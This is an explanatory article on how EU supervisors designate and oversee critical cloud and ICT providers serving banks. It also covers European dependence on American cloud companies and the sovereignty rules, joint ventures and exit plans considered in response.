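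ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities collected the registers and then assessed each provider with national regulators. They considered how much damage a failure would do, how important the provider's financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A provider that handles payments for forty large banks would score highly on all four criteria, unlike one that runs the websites for those banks' staff canteens.

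The authorities published the first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the German companies SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. A company's place on the list mostly reflects how many banks rely on it.

Supervisors can demand documents from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes to their security or their use of subcontractors. A company that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over the full six months.

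Supervisors cannot impose that penalty just because a provider rejects a recommendation. They can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to stop using the service. That threat would be hard to carry out against Microsoft, because the banks would suffer first. The law also has one rule based on location. Banks may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. This gives supervisors a company in the EU to inspect and fine, and any provider can comply without changing its owners.

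European supervisors mostly want to know whether a bank could keep operating if it lost access to its cloud servers. American proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers are aimed instead at preventing misuse of the servers.

### When the foreign supplier is American

Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European providers about 15 percent. Many European officials therefore worry about the US government as well as the Chinese government.

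One fear is that American authorities will read European data. Under a 2018 American law, courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Another fear is that the American government will cut off a service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, which also cut off European customers, was a clearer example.

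The Commission's criteria for designating countries would probably not have covered the United States, which has independent courts and does not make companies report every new flaw to the government. The criteria address spying and sabotage, but not the risk of depending on a supplier that a friendly government could order to stop supplying.

The EU has also considered ownership rules for cloud companies. A draft certification scheme would have required providers from outside the EU to form a joint venture with a European company to earn the highest security label. According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*, a later draft required them only to disclose information such as where they store data. The Commission says debates about data sovereignty helped delay the scheme, which it still had not adopted when it made its January proposal.

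A joint venture would give partial protection. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in French data centres. An American court would find it harder to obtain data from Bleu than from Microsoft. But Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop supplying them, Bleu's software would keep working but become less secure each month.

Rules that make it easier to leave a cloud provider would help customers whatever their reason for leaving. Financial firms must already have exit plans for critical services, and from January 2027 the EU's Data Act will generally ban cloud providers from charging customers to switch. A bank that has practised moving its payment system can cope better with a technical failure, a price rise or a presidential order.

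However, exit plans work only if customers can move to another provider with enough capacity. If every European customer had to leave the three American companies at once, European providers would have to grow almost sixfold, from 15 percent of the market to 85 percent. The Commission's January proposal mentions a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to address the lack of a competitive European cloud service large enough for the most critical uses. New data centres would take years to build and would probably need American chips, which the US government could also refuse to license.
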